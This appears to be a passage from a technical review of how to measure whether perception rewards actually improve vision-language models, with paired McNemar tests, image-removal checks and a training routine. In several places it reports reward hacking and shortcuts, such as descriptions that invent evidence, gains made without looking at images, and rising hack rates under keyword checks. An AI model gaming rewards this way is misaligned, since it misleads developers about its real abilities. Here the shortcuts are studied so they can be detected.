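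The check should favour Vision-SR1, because it is the same test that supplied the reward, run with a different solver. Like that test, it also passes descriptions that invent the right evidence or simply state the answer. On yes-or-no questions, such as those in HallusionBench, the judge can guess correctly from an insufficient description about half the time, which hides many shortcuts.

The shortcut rate also depends on how often the model answers correctly. In a study by Xiao and colleagues, trained annotators checked responses to 50 MathVista geometry problems for misreadings that mattered to the solution. Answer-only training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised correct answers from 30 to 38 and correct readings from 22 to 24. Correct answers based on a misreading rose from 11 to 15, so a shortcut rate calculated from these labels would rise from 22% to 30%, even though perception improved slightly.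 Developers should therefore report the share of correct descriptions alongside the shortcut rate.

### Counting the problems that changed

Scoring the same 50 problems before and after training allows a paired comparison. McNemar's test uses only the problems whose result changed. If training has no effect on perception, each of these problems is equally likely to have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

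The table groups the problems by whether the model read the image correctly before and after training. The counts of unchanged problems follow from the published totals.

| Model and training | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answer-only | 20 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Perception-R1 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 0.04 |
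| Qwen2-VL-7B, answer-only | 18 | 1 | 5 | 26 | 0.22 |

With Perception-R1, 12 problems changed. The chance that 12 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 2 and 10 is

p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² ≈ 0.04

For answer-only training of the same model, the calculation is 2 × (1 + 6 + 15) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.69. The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one or two heads in six coin tosses, and the factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction.

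Xiao and colleagues conclude that answer-only training fails to improve perception, but the six problems whose results changed are too few to establish this. Only a split of 6 to 0 would have given a p-value below 0.05. Even if training really made five in six changes an improvement, which is a strong effect, the test would detect it only about a third of the time. If the true share of improvements were two in three, as observed, a reliable test would need about 70 changed problems, or nearly 600 problems in all at the rate seen here.

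The result for Perception-R1 is stronger but only just statistically significant. If the annotators had counted one of the ten improvements as unchanged, the p-value would have been 0.07. The test also compares Perception-R1 with the untrained model, not with the answer-only model. Perception-R1 read 30 of the 50 images correctly and the answer-only model read 24, but the paper doesn't give the paired counts. If the two models differed on only six images, all in Perception-R1's favour, p would be 0.03. If they differed on 16, with 11 in Perception-R1's favour, p would be 0.21.

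### Questions that need the image

Higher benchmark scores are weak evidence of better perception, because models can improve on visual benchmarks without learning from images. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training with blank images raised accuracy on both training and test questions. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) describes similar gains in physics, which shrank as the researchers deleted text from the training questions.

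Perception can get worse while a benchmark score rises. Ye and colleagues trained a 3B model, including its image encoder, on real geometry images for 400 steps, in two runs. Benchmark accuracy rose from 0.175 to 0.436 and 0.453, but the score on a test of finding a named point and reading its coordinate fell from 0.455 to 0.407 and 0.413. This score rose slightly at first in both runs, so a check in the first 100 steps would have missed the decline.

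One test of whether perception improved uses pairs of images that differ in one visual fact. The question is the same for both images, but the correct answers differ. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a model that gives the same answer whatever the image shows scores zero.

For an existing benchmark, a developer can measure how much of the accuracy survives without the image. Ye and colleagues correct for guessing:

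retention = (accuracy without the image − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance)

On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, an untrained 3B model scored 0.465 with the image and 0.394 without it, where chance was 0.260. Retention, the share of the above-chance score that remained without the image, was therefore about 0.66, compared with 0.27 on BLINK, a test of visual perception. Many of the perception rewards described earlier were evaluated partly on MathVerse, so gains on it need support from other tests.

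Removing only part of the image is harder to interpret. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), two models lost only about 3% on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if an object is present, when the researchers discarded three quarters of the image tokens. POPE may hardly test vision, or the remaining quarter may be enough to recognize an object such as a chair.

Image-only questions, in which the question itself is part of the picture, remove the help that models get from separate text. The table shows how many points Perception-R1 gained over answer-only training:

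| Student and benchmark | Whole benchmark | Image-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVerse | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU-Pro | +4.2 | +3.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MathVerse | +4.2 | +6.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MMMU-Pro | +2.8 | +3.9 |

If the gains came mainly from perception, they should be larger on image-only questions. This is true for Qwen2-VL but not for Qwen2.5-VL. These questions also test how well a model reads printed text, so they can't replace labelled descriptions.

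Attention measurements are even less direct, because they don't show whether the model read the right value. Li and colleagues found that Vision-SR1 increased attention to the image by up to 10.2% in early and late layers, but they compared it only with the untrained model. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) combined attention measurements with more direct evidence. They trained agents in four environments and tested them on separate questions about what the images showed. After training, the agents answered these questions better. Simple classifiers could also extract more visual information from the language model's layers, but about the same amount from the image encoder. The agents therefore seem to have made better use of what the encoder already supplied. If the same is true of training with perception rewards, those rewards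 will do little for details that the encoder doesn't capture.

### A routine for one training run

1. **Before training**, set aside a few hundred labelled images that resemble the real task and divide them into two halves. Save the starting model's descriptions of all of them.
2. **At regular intervals**, sample several descriptions of each image in one half. Record the mean reward, the share of right descriptions, the pass rates for right and wrong ones, r within groups, length and repetition.
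3. **Choose the version** with the best perception and answer accuracy on that half, even if a later version has a higher reward.
4. **After training**, use the other half to compare the chosen model with both the starting model and an answer-only model. Apply McNemar's test to one description per image, and report the number of changes in each direction.
5. **Add tests that need the image**, such as image-only questions and paired images, and repeat them with the image removed.

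The labels should come from people, from the program that drew the images, or from a checker that was not used in training. Yao and colleagues found that adding a keyword check for visual evidence to an answer-based reward increased reward hacking at every model size, for example from 25.5% to 27.7% of responses at 2B. On charts, using a model judge instead of the keyword check reduced reward hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. But they used the same model for evaluation, so the reduction may partly reflect responses that suited this judge. People who label the descriptions should not know which model wrote each one.

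A developer who has the resources for another run can also randomly shuffle the perception rewards within each group. This keeps the average reward the same but removes any information about which description is right. If the model trained on shuffled rewards improves as much as the one trained on real rewards, the gain came from something else, such as the layout or the length penalty.
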